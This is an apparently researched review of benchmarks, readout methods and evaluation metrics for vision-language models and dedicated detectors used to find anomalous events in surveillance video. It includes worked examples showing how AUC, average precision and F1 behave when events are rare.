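# Benchmarking vision-language models for anomaly detection in surveillance video, and evaluating their explanations

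## What counts as an abnormal event, and what are the systems tested on?

Video anomaly detection means finding unusual events in mostly ordinary footage. In surveillance, these events include fights, thefts, road accidents and fires. Cities, shops and transport operators run more cameras than their staff can watch, so the aim is software that picks out the few seconds a person should look at. For most of the field's history, that software has been a dedicated detector, a model trained only to give frames or short clips an anomaly score. Vision-language models now compete with these detectors. They are general models that take images or video plus text and answer in text, so they can explain an event as well as flag it.

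### Abnormal for which camera?

Whether an event is abnormal can depend on where and when it happens. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares a picture of a fight in a boxing ring with one of a fight in the audience, and only the second should raise an alarm. *UBnormal* (Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a truck, which is normal on a street but abnormal in a pedestrian area. Activity that is routine in front of a shop at noon may not be routine there at three in the morning.

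The strictest definition based on this dependence comes from *Street Scene* (Ramachandra and Jones, 2019). It starts from training video of one scene that contains only normal events, and defines an anomaly as a part of later video, limited in space and time, that is "significantly different from anything occurring in the training video". Ramachandra and Jones concede that "significantly different" is hard to pin down and depends on the application. Even so, under their definition, general knowledge can't replace video of the scene. If people never walk on one particular patch of grass, a system can learn that only from video of that patch. Footage from other cameras and knowledge of what grass is don't help, because people may walk freely on the lawn ten metres away.

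Much of the field uses a looser meaning, in which an anomaly is anything on a list of harmful events. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, chose 13 categories, including robbery, arson and shoplifting, for their effect on public safety. The same list can be used across cameras, unlike a model of a single street corner. Both meanings cover a burglary, but a jaywalker on a street where everyone else uses the pavement is abnormal without being on any list of crimes.

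Disputes about whether a test set is "realistic" often come down to whether "abnormal" means dangerous or just different from what is normal in one scene. ShanghaiTech, a widely used set of campus videos, counts cyclists on a walkway as abnormal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* that treating biking and driving as anomalies does not match real life. Their objection is fair if the detector is meant to find dangerous events, but the label makes sense under the one-scene definition because the training footage shows people on foot.

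### Three families of system

Normal-only detectors follow the strict definition. They train only on ordinary footage and give high scores to whatever departs from it. (Papers usually call this semi-supervised, sometimes unsupervised.) In *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, for example, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017) train a network to predict a video frame from the four before it. Because the network has trained only on normal video, it predicts a walking pedestrian well, while a bicycle or a fight comes out blurred. The system measures how closely each predicted frame matches the real one, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 within each test video, and leaves the user to choose a cut-off. Because of the rescaling, the worst-predicted frame of every video gets the most suspicious score possible, even if nothing abnormal happened in that video. Normal-only detectors in general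 raise false alarms on unfamiliar behaviour, since no training set covers everything harmless, and a powerful enough network may predict an abnormal event well and miss it.

Weakly supervised detectors do see abnormal footage in training, but with only one label per video. The label gives "normal" or "abnormal" and leaves out when the event occurs. Marking the exact seconds in thousands of videos would be slow and expensive. Sultani and colleagues turned these coarse labels into a detector with multiple-instance learning, which works as follows. They cut each video into 32 equal segments, and a small network gives every segment a score between 0 and 1. In an abnormal video at least one segment must contain the event, and the best guess is the segment with the highest score. In a normal video the highest-scoring segment is by definition a mistake. Training compares just these two segments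 and pushes them apart, using the loss

loss = max(0, 1 − top score in the abnormal video + top score in the normal video).

If the top scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. The loss reaches zero only when the scores are 1 and 0. Two more terms favour scores that change smoothly from one segment to the next and stay low for most of the video, on the assumption that real events are brief.

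With an alarm cut-off of 0.5, this detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on the normal test videos, compared with 27.2% for a normal-only network that Sultani and colleagues trained on the same collection. The comparison somewhat favors weak supervision, because the collection combines footage from many cameras and normal-only detectors do best when they learn one place. The test videos also contain the same kinds of event as the training videos, so a good result is no evidence that the detector would catch kinds of event it wasn't trained on.

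Vision-language models need neither sort of training. A training-free system uses pretrained models with prompts and some processing of the output, without changing the models' weights. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, used the simplest version. They cut surveillance video into pieces of one to three seconds, gave each piece to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and told it to answer 1 for anomalous and 0 for normal. Other systems add more steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Networking Systems for Video Anomaly Detection*, describe LAVAD, in which one model writes captions for the frames and a language model turns the captions into anomaly scores, and AnomalyRuler, in which a language model derives rules from a few normal reference videos and then applies them. Holmes-VAD is not training-free, since its developers tuned a vision-language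 model on a large set of instructions about anomalies.

In the simplest version, the model's idea of what is normal comes from its pretraining and the wording of the prompt, and the camera provides only the clip itself. Mumcu and colleagues regard this as a step away from the real task, because such a model responds to familiar actions like fighting wherever they occur. They also acknowledge that a general model needs no retraining for each new camera and can catch the common emergencies. Researchers have mostly chosen the general approach. Among 46 papers on the task at five major conferences in 2024 and 2025, Mumcu and colleagues counted 20 that used weak supervision across many scenes and 16 that relied on a language model's built-in idea of what is normal. None of the 46 built a model of what is normal at each location within a scene.

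### Labels for frames, clips and videos

Test results depend on whether labels apply to whole videos, clips or single frames. Frame labels record when each event starts and stops, but annotators do not always agree on those times. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, found that annotators disagreed more about when an event ends than about when it begins. A clip is a short piece of video, often one to a few seconds long, that a system judges as one unit. Clip labels matter most for vision-language models, which usually receive clips.

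Researchers normally derive clip labels from frame labels, which can change the prevalence, or share of test items that are abnormal. Yao and colleagues label a clip abnormal if any of its frames is abnormal. If a one-minute video has an event from second 11 to second 16, 8% of its frames are abnormal, and so are 8% of its one-second clips (5 of 60). With three-second clips, the event touches 3 of 20, so the prevalence rises to 15%. Several common scores change with prevalence.

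### The test sets

Seven collections carry most of the evidence on how well these systems work.

| Test set | Source | Size | Labels | Abnormal share of test frames | Suited to testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Surveillance videos from the web | 1,900 videos, 128 hours | Video (training), frame (test) | 7.6% | Known kinds of crime and accident across many cameras |
| XD-Violence | Films and YouTube | 4,754 videos, 217 hours | Video (training), frame (test) | 22.7% | Violence, with sound |
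| ShanghaiTech | Recorded on a campus, 13 scenes | 437 videos | Frame and pixel | About 40% | Normal-only detection over several cameras |
| CHAD | Actors in one car park, four cameras | 1.15 million frames | Frame, plus body positions | About 47% | Human behaviour in one place |
| MSAD | Surveillance videos from the web, 14 settings | 720 videos | Video (training), frame (test) | Half or two thirds of test videos | Variety of settings, including fires and leaks |
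| UBnormal | Computer animation, 29 scenes | 543 videos | Pixel | 53.8% | Kinds of event absent from training |
| Street Scene | One fixed camera over a street | 81 sequences | Boxes around each event | About 30% | The particular rules of one place |

UCF-Crime is the standard dataset for weak supervision. Sultani and colleagues searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages and excluded videos that were edited, staged as pranks or filmed by hand. They kept 950 abnormal and 950 normal videos and set aside 290 for testing. XD-Violence is larger but less like surveillance footage. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Not only Look, but also Listen*, took its videos from 91 films as well as YouTube, covering six classes of violence from fighting to explosions. They collected non-violent videos with backgrounds like those of the violent ones, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising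 the setting. The films are a drawback for anyone interested in security cameras, because directors frame and edit fights so that viewers notice them.

The other datasets are closer to the one-camera idea. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes typical ShanghaiTech footage as people walking along a university pavement, with cyclists, skateboarders and fights as the anomalies. The dataset's original split has 330 normal training videos and 107 test videos, and work that trains only on normal videos, such as *MS2CAST* (2026), still uses it. Weak supervision needs abnormal training videos, so other researchers moved some of the abnormal test videos into the training set, as *A Lightweight Video Anomaly Detection Model with Weak Supervision* (2023) explains. Two papers can therefore report ShanghaiTech results based on different test videos.

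Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2022) made *CHAD* by filming 13 actors performing 22 abnormal behaviours, from fighting to littering and pickpocketing, in a commercial car park. They argue that web collections like UCF-Crime "could be considered a different task altogether". Zhu and colleagues built MSAD to cover a wider range of settings. It has 35 kinds of human anomaly and 20 that don't centre on people, such as floods and falling trees. Its two separate test protocols cover models trained only on normal video and models trained with weak supervision.

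UBnormal avoids the ethical problem of hurting people to obtain footage. Acsintoae and colleagues animated characters over photographs of real places, which gave them exact labels for every pixel and let them put different kinds of event in the training and test sets. A good result on UBnormal is evidence that a detector can handle kinds of event it wasn't trained on, although the figures are not real people. For Street Scene, by contrast, Ramachandra and Jones filmed a real two-lane street over two summers, only by day and without actors. A general notion of danger is little help in detecting its 205 test events, which are minor infractions including 61 cases of jaywalking, 42 cyclists outside their lane and 11 dogs on the pavement.

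The shares of abnormal frames in the table are far higher than a working camera would record, partly because of how researchers divide the data. In CHAD as a whole, 5% of frames are abnormal. For normal-only training, however, 94% of the normal frames go into the training set and all the abnormal frames go into the test set, which raises the abnormal share of the test set to 47%. For UCF-Crime, *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (2026) reports 84,331 abnormal test frames and just over a million normal ones. This abnormal share of 7.6% is the closest of the seven to real-world rates, but it is still high for most cameras.

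### Counting right and wrong alarms

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. An alarm on an abnormal item is a true positive, and an alarm on a normal item is a false positive. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of abnormal items that raise an alarm. If a test has 1,000 clips, 50 of them abnormal, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises 80 alarms, 40 of them right, its precision is 50% (40 of 80) and its recall is 80% (40 of 50). At a threshold of 0.8, the same detector raises 25 alarms, 20 of them right, so precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 40%. Which threshold is better depends on whether a missed event or an unnecessary check is worse for the operator.

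A model that answers only yes or no has no score to adjust, so it gives a single pair of precision and recall values. For dedicated detectors, papers usually report a metric that summarizes performance over all thresholds, such as AUC or average precision. When events are rare, these metrics behave very differently from a single-threshold score like F1.

Scores also depend on whether frames or events are counted. Under the usual frame-by-frame count, a detector that flags 15 frames of a 150-frame robbery has a recall of 10%, although the guard has already had the alert. Counting frames can also be too generous. Ramachandra and Jones point out that a frame counts as a correct detection even when the flagged pixels are nowhere near the event, so a detector that reacts to a waving flag while someone jaywalks below gets full credit. They proposed counting events instead. Under their method, a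 detection needs some overlap with the right region in at least a tenth of the event's frames, and every wrongly flagged region is a separate false positive. Few researchers have adopted checks of this kind, and only 5 of the 46 recent papers that Mumcu and colleagues surveyed tested whether the system had found the right part of the picture.

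## How does a vision-language model turn video into an anomaly decision?

A vision-language model produces text, but a security operator needs an alarm, or at least a score for each moment of footage. The software around the model produces these in six steps. It samples frames, groups them into clips, asks the model a question, converts the reply into a number, smooths the numbers over time and compares them with a threshold. The rule for converting the reply, called the readout, differs more between systems than any other step, and in some tests it matters more than the size of the model.

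### From one minute of footage to clips

A minute of surveillance video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, far more than these systems show a model at once. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) cut video into 16-frame segments, each about half a second long. For each segment, they show the model eight frames spread over the surrounding ten seconds. A minute of video takes more than a hundred of these queries. The eight frames are over a second apart, so the model can miss a quick blow that falls between two of them.

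The ten-second window gives the model some context but makes the timing less precise. The window around second 8 runs from second 3 to second 13, so it includes the start of the struggle. A correct "yes" for that window counts as a false alarm at second 8, before the struggle starts.

Seeing several frames helps the model, though apparently not because it follows the action. In *Probe-VAD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on UCF-Crime and got an AUC of 83.2% with one frame per clip, 86.3% with several frames in order, and 86.1% with the same frames shuffled. This apparent insensitivity to order is a weakness for detecting theft, because a person taking a bag can produce the same frames as a person leaving one, in reverse order.

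Most systems also judge each clip on its own. Scores can then fluctuate during a single fight, and the model may describe the fight differently in each clip (Piehl and Ye, 2026). *LATERN*, their system, adds a short summary of earlier footage to the prompt after checking that the summary fits the current frames. *EventVAD* (2025) instead divides the video into event units before scoring.

The prompt then specifies what the model should look for. Song and Lee ask the model to say in one word whether the clip is "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous". A prompt like this defines "abnormal" by a list of harms.

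### What a one-word answer throws away

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and the system normally keeps only the most probable one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.94 for one clip and 0.56 for another, the output is "yes" both times, which hides that the first clip was the clearer case. Song and Lee call this loss of ranking information "rank compression". It matters because AUC and average precision depend only on how the scores rank abnormal items against normal ones.

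For example, suppose the system cuts the one-minute forecourt video into ten six-second clips. The struggle spans clips 2 and 3, but only its first second falls in clip 2. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Clip | What happens | True label | Probability of "yes" | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People walk past | Normal | 0.04 | No |
| 2 | Struggle begins in the last second | Abnormal | 0.45 | No |
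| 3 | Struggle over the bag | Abnormal | 0.94 | Yes |
| 4 | Passers-by gather round | Normal | 0.60 | Yes |
| 5 | They disperse | Normal | 0.12 | No |
| 6 | Quiet | Normal | 0.05 | No |
| 7 | Someone runs for a train | Normal | 0.20 | No |
| 8 | Quiet | Normal | 0.03 | No |
| 9 | A group arrives | Normal | 0.08 | No |
| 10 | Quiet | Normal | 0.02 | No |

AUC is the share of abnormal–normal pairs in which the abnormal clip scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Two abnormal and eight normal clips make 16 pairs. When the clips are scored by probability, only the pair of clip 2 and clip 4 is ranked wrongly, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. When they are scored by the words alone, clip 3 ties with clip 4 and beats the other seven normal clips, for 7.5 points. Clip 2 loses to clip 4 and ties with the other seven, for 3.5 points. The AUC falls to 11/16, or 0.69.

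Average precision falls further when the words replace the probabilities. Ranking the clips by probability gives a precision of 1 at clip 3 and 2/3 at clip 2, which average 0.83. The words allow only two cut-offs. Flagging every "yes" gives a precision of 1/2 and flagging everything gives 2/10, which average 0.35. An operator who wanted to catch clip 2 could lower the probability threshold to 0.4 and get one false alarm, but would have to flag the whole minute if only the words were available.

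Song and Lee measured this loss on four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V-4.5. They used UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and two sets of product photographs with defects. They also varied the permitted answers over seven scales, from yes/no to the 91 numbers between 0.0 and 9.0. For each input they computed the probability of every permitted answer and then scored it in two ways. One score was the value of the most probable answer. The other was the average value of all the answers, weighted by probability:

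score = sum over answers of (value of the answer × its probability).

For a yes/no question, this is the probability of "yes". Both scores come from the same model, frames and prompt, so any difference between them comes from the readout. The figures below are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Permitted answers | UCF-Crime AUC, top answer | UCF-Crime AUC, probabilities | XD-Violence AP, top answer | XD-Violence AP, probabilities |
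|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 72.20 | 85.32 | 49.44 | 68.98 |
| Whole numbers 0–9 | 78.71 | 84.38 | 58.71 | 66.94 |
| 0.0–9.0 in tenths | 79.73 | 84.22 | 60.22 | 66.85 |
| Mean of all seven scales | 76.95 | 84.61 | 56.17 | 67.15 |

The probability-weighted score beat the models' written answers in all 112 comparisons of model, scale and dataset. The mean gains were larger on the photographs, at 16.5 and 20.0 points. To find out why, Song and Lee kept the order of the written answers and used the probabilities only to break ties. That recovered at least 95% of the average gap on every dataset, but only about three quarters on the video datasets at the finest scale. On UCF-Crime, each model stayed about seven points short even with the best possible yes/no threshold, chosen using the test labels, so a badly placed threshold was not the main problem on video.

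Model size mattered much less than whether the score came from the model's words or its probabilities. On UCF-Crime, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached an AUC of 87.5% with probabilities, while the 32-billion version reached 86.8% with probabilities and 76.2% with words. A poor score from a yes/no system is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise the events.

Ties also make the reported scores depend on how researchers calculate them. The original UCF-Crime evaluation code processes tied frames one at a time, so the AUC depends on their order in the file. For the words in the forecourt example, it could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94. In Song and Lee's experiments, the gap between the lowest and highest possible AUC averaged 31 points for written answers and 0.2 points for probabilities. Average precision has a similar problem when researchers join the points of the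 precision-recall curve with straight lines. For Qwen3-VL-8B's yes/no answers on XD-Violence, this gave an area of 74.1%, although no threshold had a precision above 52.2%. The stepwise calculation gave 50.7%. The probabilities scored about 70% either way, so they looked worse than the yes/no answers with straight lines and better with the stepwise calculation.

### Asking for a number

Models asked for an anomaly score from 0 to 1 reuse a few values, even though the scale allows many levels of suspicion. Song and Lee's models used an average of 13.5 of the 91 numbers available. Gu and colleagues asked VideoLLaMA3-7B to choose one of ten severity values for each of 69,634 clips from UCF-Crime, and it gave the same value for 47% of them. When they instead averaged the ten values, weighted by the model's probability for each, the AUC rose from 70.2% to 84.4%.

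Gu and colleagues propose Probe-VAD, a readout in which the model answers ten yes/no questions about whether a clip's severity is at least 0.1, at least 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. The score is the average probability of "yes". This uses the ordering of the levels, since a clip with a severity of at least 0.8 must also pass every lower level. Probe-VAD added 1.8 points on UCF-Crime and less than one on MSAD and XD-Violence, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the probabilities at all.

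Probabilities are not always available. Song and Lee tested only open models, where they could compute them, not commercial services. The Gemini system of Yao and colleagues, described earlier, records only 0 or 1. One workaround is to ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. In Song and Lee's simulations, this score improved steadily with more samples, but 256 samples per input still fell short of the true probability. A majority vote didn't help, because the result is again one word.

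### Captions, learned questions and rules

Other systems change what the model reads or what it has to answer. LAVAD has a language model score written captions of the video. According to *Decision Readouts for Text-Mediated Video Anomaly Detection* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it captions the frames, cleans up the captions, summarises them over a window of about ten seconds, has the language model rate the summary, and refines the rating by retrieving related moments. The cleaning step can bring in a description from elsewhere in the video. The scoring prompt tells the language model to act as law enforcement, according to *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025). The process is slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that it takes about two seconds per frame and that summarising is the slowest step.

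The language model in this chain never receives the video. If clip 3 shows a struggle but its caption reads "two people stand close together on a forecourt", no later step can recover the struggle. Gu and colleagues measured this loss by giving their readout either the clip or a caption of it. On UCF-Crime, the AUC was 86.3% with video and 80.7% with captions, but the difference was under one point on MSAD and XD-Violence. They didn't establish which visual details the captions missed.

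Rank compression adds to the problem. Qin and colleagues took LAVAD's stored captions and changed only how a small language model, Qwen3-4B, turned them into scores. On UCF-Crime, a written rating had an AUC of 51%, about chance, while a probability-weighted rating reached 66%. The difference is in the same direction as Song and Lee's, but the sample had only 40 videos across two datasets, with ten abnormal moments from UCF-Crime. The uncertainty interval for the 66% runs from 49% to 85%.

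*VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) improves the questions given to a single vision-language model without changing its weights. Like weak supervision, the method needs training videos with one label each. One copy of the model receives eight frames from a video and the current questions, and answers whether the video is abnormal. Another copy receives the frames, the answers and the correct labels, and writes a better set of questions. These steps repeat, and the system keeps the questions with the best accuracy on validation videos.

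On UCF-Crime, the loop started with one question about suspicious people or objects and ended with five, about people, vehicles, objects, visible damage and unusual sounds. The model receives only still frames, so it can't check for sounds. The AUC was 78.8% with no guiding questions, 81.2% with the starting question and 86.6% with the learned set. Questions learned by a larger version of the same model, or from XD-Violence, transferred poorly, with an AUC of about 80.4%, slightly below the starting question.

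*Follow the Rules* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces AnomalyRuler, the system that comes closest to the one-scene definition of abnormal. Yang and colleagues noticed that the vision-language model GPT-4V treats skateboarding as normal, although a campus may forbid it. Their system therefore starts from a few frames of normal footage. A vision-language model describes the frames, and a language model uses the descriptions to write rules for what is normal and, by contrast, what is abnormal. If everyone in the frames is walking, the rules list cycling, scooting and skateboarding as abnormal. The system repeats this with different frames and keeps the rules that recur, so that one mistaken description has little effect on the final rules.

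At test time, the vision-language model describes each frame, and the system marks the frame abnormal if the description contains a keyword from the rules, such as "riding". The system smooths these marks over time, then edits the descriptions to fit the smoothed marks by adding a sentence about a person riding or deleting the words that mention it. Finally, a language model rechecks the result against the rules. The text it receives may therefore differ from what the vision-language model wrote about the frame.

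After smoothing, a frame counts as abnormal only if most of the smoothed values around it exceed the average for the whole video. Taken literally, this rule means that if a cyclist appears in every frame, all the values equal the average, so the system marks the whole video normal and removes the cycling from the descriptions.

### Smoothing and the threshold

Events last longer than one clip, so most systems let neighbouring clips influence each other. In the forecourt example, each clip's score can be the average of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Clip 2 then rises from 0 to 0.33 because its neighbour, clip 3, is a "yes". Averaging breaks some of the ties between clips, which raises AUC from 0.69 to 0.88 and average precision from 0.35 to 0.50 without any new output from the model.

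Much of VERA's accuracy comes from this stage. Its raw yes/no answers gave an AUC of 76.1% on UCF-Crime. Averaging each clip's answer with those of similar-looking clips in the same video raised the AUC to 84.5%, and smoothing the scores over time raised it to 85.5%. Ye and colleagues then multiply each frame's score by a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the video, which brings the AUC to 86.6%. The curve suits edited test videos, where the event often sits near the middle, but continuous footage has no middle. In the forecourt minute, it would lower the scores for a struggle that comes early.

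Song and Lee found that heavy smoothing cut the average advantage of probabilities from 7.7 to 2.3 points on UCF-Crime, and from 11.0 to 3.0 on XD-Violence. Smoothing therefore makes up for much of a poor readout. However, a system that averages over later clips has to wait for them, which delays its decision. A system can compare clips across a whole video only after the recording ends.

The last step is to choose a threshold, which researchers can skip when they report AUC or average precision. A threshold of 0.5 is natural if the score is a real probability, but it may not be. Qin and colleagues tested this for Qwen3-4B and for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes/no question, by measuring the average squared difference between each probability and the true label of 0 or 1. On the UCF-Crime captions, the error was 0.115 for Qwen and 0.093 for Jev. Always predicting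 a probability of zero would have given an error of 0.050.

A threshold strict enough for daily use also misses many abnormal frames. When Song and Lee allowed false alarms on at most 1% of normal frames, the best thresholds caught 1.0% of the abnormal frames in UCF-Crime using written answers and 16.5% using probabilities. Even a 1% false alarm rate means about 14 minutes of false alarms a day on a quiet camera.

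### Training the model to give better scores

Developers can also change the model itself. The common tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A.

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their narrow dimension is r, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

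Holmes-VAU uses LoRA to tune a vision-language model on video clips with detailed written descriptions of anomalies, so it learns to describe events as well as recognise them. Lin, Qu and colleagues object in *A Unified Reasoning Framework for Holistic Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Analysis* (2025) that this needs expensive annotation and ties the model to the kinds of event in its training set. An earlier system, VAD-LLaMA, described in *Video Anomaly Detection and Explanation via Large Language Models* (2024), reduced the annotation cost with a three-stage training method and added a component for long-range context. Ye and colleagues argue that tuned models also lose some ability to answer general follow-up questions.

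Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a small scoring head on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, used such heads to measure how much information the hidden states contain that the model's answer leaves out. Their baseline was the model's raw score for "Abnormal" minus its raw score for "Normal", rather than its one-word answer. This difference varies continuously, so rank compression can't explain what they found. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on XD-Violence.

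| Readout | Average precision |
|---|---|
| The model's own "Abnormal" minus "Normal" score | 72.9% |
| Simple scoring head on the last hidden state, trained with video labels | 87.6% |
| Best single direction in that hidden state, fitted with frame labels | 95.9% |
| The same method on the hidden states of all tokens | 96.5% |

Huang and colleagues call this gap representation–behaviour misalignment. The model chooses its answer by measuring how far the hidden state points along a fixed direction, from the word "Normal" towards the word "Abnormal". The direction that best separates normal from abnormal clips is 76 degrees away from this one. As a simplified example, suppose one coordinate of the state tracks violence and another tracks darkness, which is irrelevant. A direction 76 degrees from the violence axis would give violence a weight of 0.24 and darkness a weight of 0.97, so a dark,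 peaceful street could score as more abnormal than a fight in daylight.

They calculate that this misdirection accounts for 97.5% of the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, and for more than 96% with two other datasets and two other models. The two highest figures rely on frame labels that a weakly supervised system doesn't have, so 87.6% is a fairer estimate of what such a system can achieve.

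They also traced where in the network the problem arises. A scoring head could separate the clips well by the middle layers, but separation along the "Normal" to "Abnormal" direction stayed low until block 20 of 32. There it more than tripled in a single attention step, which moves information between tokens.

Their remedy, Representation–Behavior Alignment, works at that point. The scoring head first labels the training clips as normal or abnormal. LoRA then adjusts only the attention weights in blocks 20 and 21, about 0.012% of the model, using the loss

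loss = max(0, 2 − y × d),

where y is +1 for a clip labelled abnormal and −1 for a normal one, and d is the model's own "Abnormal" minus "Normal" score. Training stops pushing a clip once its score is on the correct side by at least 2. It took under two hours on one graphics processor.

Average precision on XD-Violence rose from 72.9% to 83.0%, and AUC on UCF-Crime rose from 77.1% to 87.0%. The same correction in blocks 5 and 6 had almost no effect (73.1% on XD-Violence), which supports the diagnosis of where the problem occurs. The gain was smallest on UBnormal, whose test events are of different types from those in training. AUC there rose from 72.9% to 76.8%, compared with 85.2% for the scoring head.

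On all three datasets, the repaired model still scored below the scoring head that supplied its training labels, so an operator who wants only alarms would do better with the head. Huang and colleagues prefer the repaired model because it produces the decision and the written explanation in one process. But when they also trained the same small set of weights to write explanations, average precision fell back to 72.8%, erasing the whole gain.

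## What do AUC, average precision and F1 tell us when events are rare?

Abnormal events may make up a fifth of a surveillance test set but only a minute or two of a day's footage from a working camera. When a detector moves from the test set to the camera, its AUC can stay the same while its average precision and F1 fall sharply. None of the three metrics gives the number of false alarms an operator will have to check.

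### The three formulas

An item here is a frame or a clip. Let TP and FP be the numbers of true and false positives, and FN the number of abnormal items that raise no alarm. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 leaves out normal items that raise no alarm, so a detector gets no credit for staying silent through a quiet night. It also covers only one threshold and gives precision and recall equal weight. An F1 of 0.65 can describe a system that misses half the events (93% precision, 50% recall) or one that catches nearly all of them but is wrong in half its alarms (50% precision, 93% recall).

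AUC, the share of abnormal–normal pairs that the scores rank correctly, involves no threshold:

AUC = P(abnormal score > normal score) + ½ × P(equal scores).

Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged. Suarez and Naval (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection*, count this as both a strength and a weakness. They see it as a weakness because AUC is of little use to someone who needs meaningful probabilities or a low false-positive rate.

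Average precision lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there:

AP = sum over steps k of (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k.

Average precision and F1 change with prevalence, unlike AUC, because both depend on precision. All three metrics treat frames or clips as separate items, so they don't measure when in an event the alarm came or how many separate alerts the operator received.

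### The same detector on a quieter camera

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on a share R of abnormal clips (its recall) and on a share f of normal clips (its false-positive rate). If the prevalence is p, true alarms make up pR of all clips and false alarms make up (1 − p)f. Therefore

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to one detector with R = 0.5 and f = 0.01. The last column gives the F1 of a system that answers "abnormal" to everything.

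| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 of always answering "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 93% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 7.6% (UCF-Crime) | 80% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The detector is the same in every row. Its F1 barely changes between 50% and 7.6%, the range of most test sets, but falls to 0.09 at 0.1%. On a real camera, f may also change because a new scene can be harder or easier than the test footage, but F1 would fall even if f stayed fixed.

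One camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day. With f = 0.01, the detector raises up to 288 false alarms a day, or 12 an hour. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 29 of the clips are abnormal and the detector catches about 14 of them, so about one alarm in 21 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, f would have to drop to 0.0005, or about 14 false alarms a day.

### Always answering "abnormal"

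A system that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. Putting these into the F1 formula gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

A detector should get no credit for an F1 below this value, which can be reached without looking at the video. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging everything also gives the highest expected F1 for a system whose scores carry no information. Its expected precision is p whichever items it flags, so each extra alarm raises expected recall without lowering expected precision.

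The baseline matters because video test sets contain so many abnormal frames. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors that work from body poses on four datasets: ShanghaiTech, CHAD, NWPU Campus (another set of campus videos) and HuVAD (a larger set of videos of human behaviour). The paper gives the frame counts needed to calculate the baseline.

| Test set | Abnormal frames | F1 of always answering "abnormal" | Best F1 of the three detectors |
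|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 41% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| CHAD | 47% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| HuVAD | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| NWPU Campus | 17% | 0.29 | 0.33 |

On CHAD, all three detectors have a much lower F1 than a system that ignores the video. Their AUCs of 0.55 to 0.57 show that their scores carry a little information, but events are so common in CHAD that F1 favors raising more alarms. To a reader who doesn't know the prevalence, an F1 of 0.54 on CHAD looks better than 0.33 on NWPU Campus, although only the NWPU Campus score is above its baseline.

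### Choosing the threshold on the test set

F1 needs a threshold, and researchers who choose the one that gives the best F1 on the test set overstate performance. In the ten forecourt clips of the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two abnormal clips and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.50. A threshold of 0.4 catches both with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.80. Researchers would need the labels to know to choose 0.4, and it may work poorly on the next minute of footage.

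When many thresholds are compared on the same data, the one with the highest F1 wins partly by luck, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. They simulated a million items whose scores had nothing to do with the labels and picked the threshold with the highest F1. When positives were rare, that threshold usually flagged only a small fraction of the items, because a few of the top-ranked items happened to be positive, even though flagging everything has the highest expected F1 for such scores. The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate footage and keep it fixed.

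Rashvand and colleagues chose thresholds using the test scores, separately for each detector and dataset, so the F1 scores in the table above are probably somewhat too high. One of their two thresholds is set at the equal error rate, where the share of normal frames flagged equals the share of abnormal frames missed. The lowest equal error rate in their tests was 22%, on ShanghaiTech. At that rate, a full day of normal footage would produce more than five hours of false alarms.

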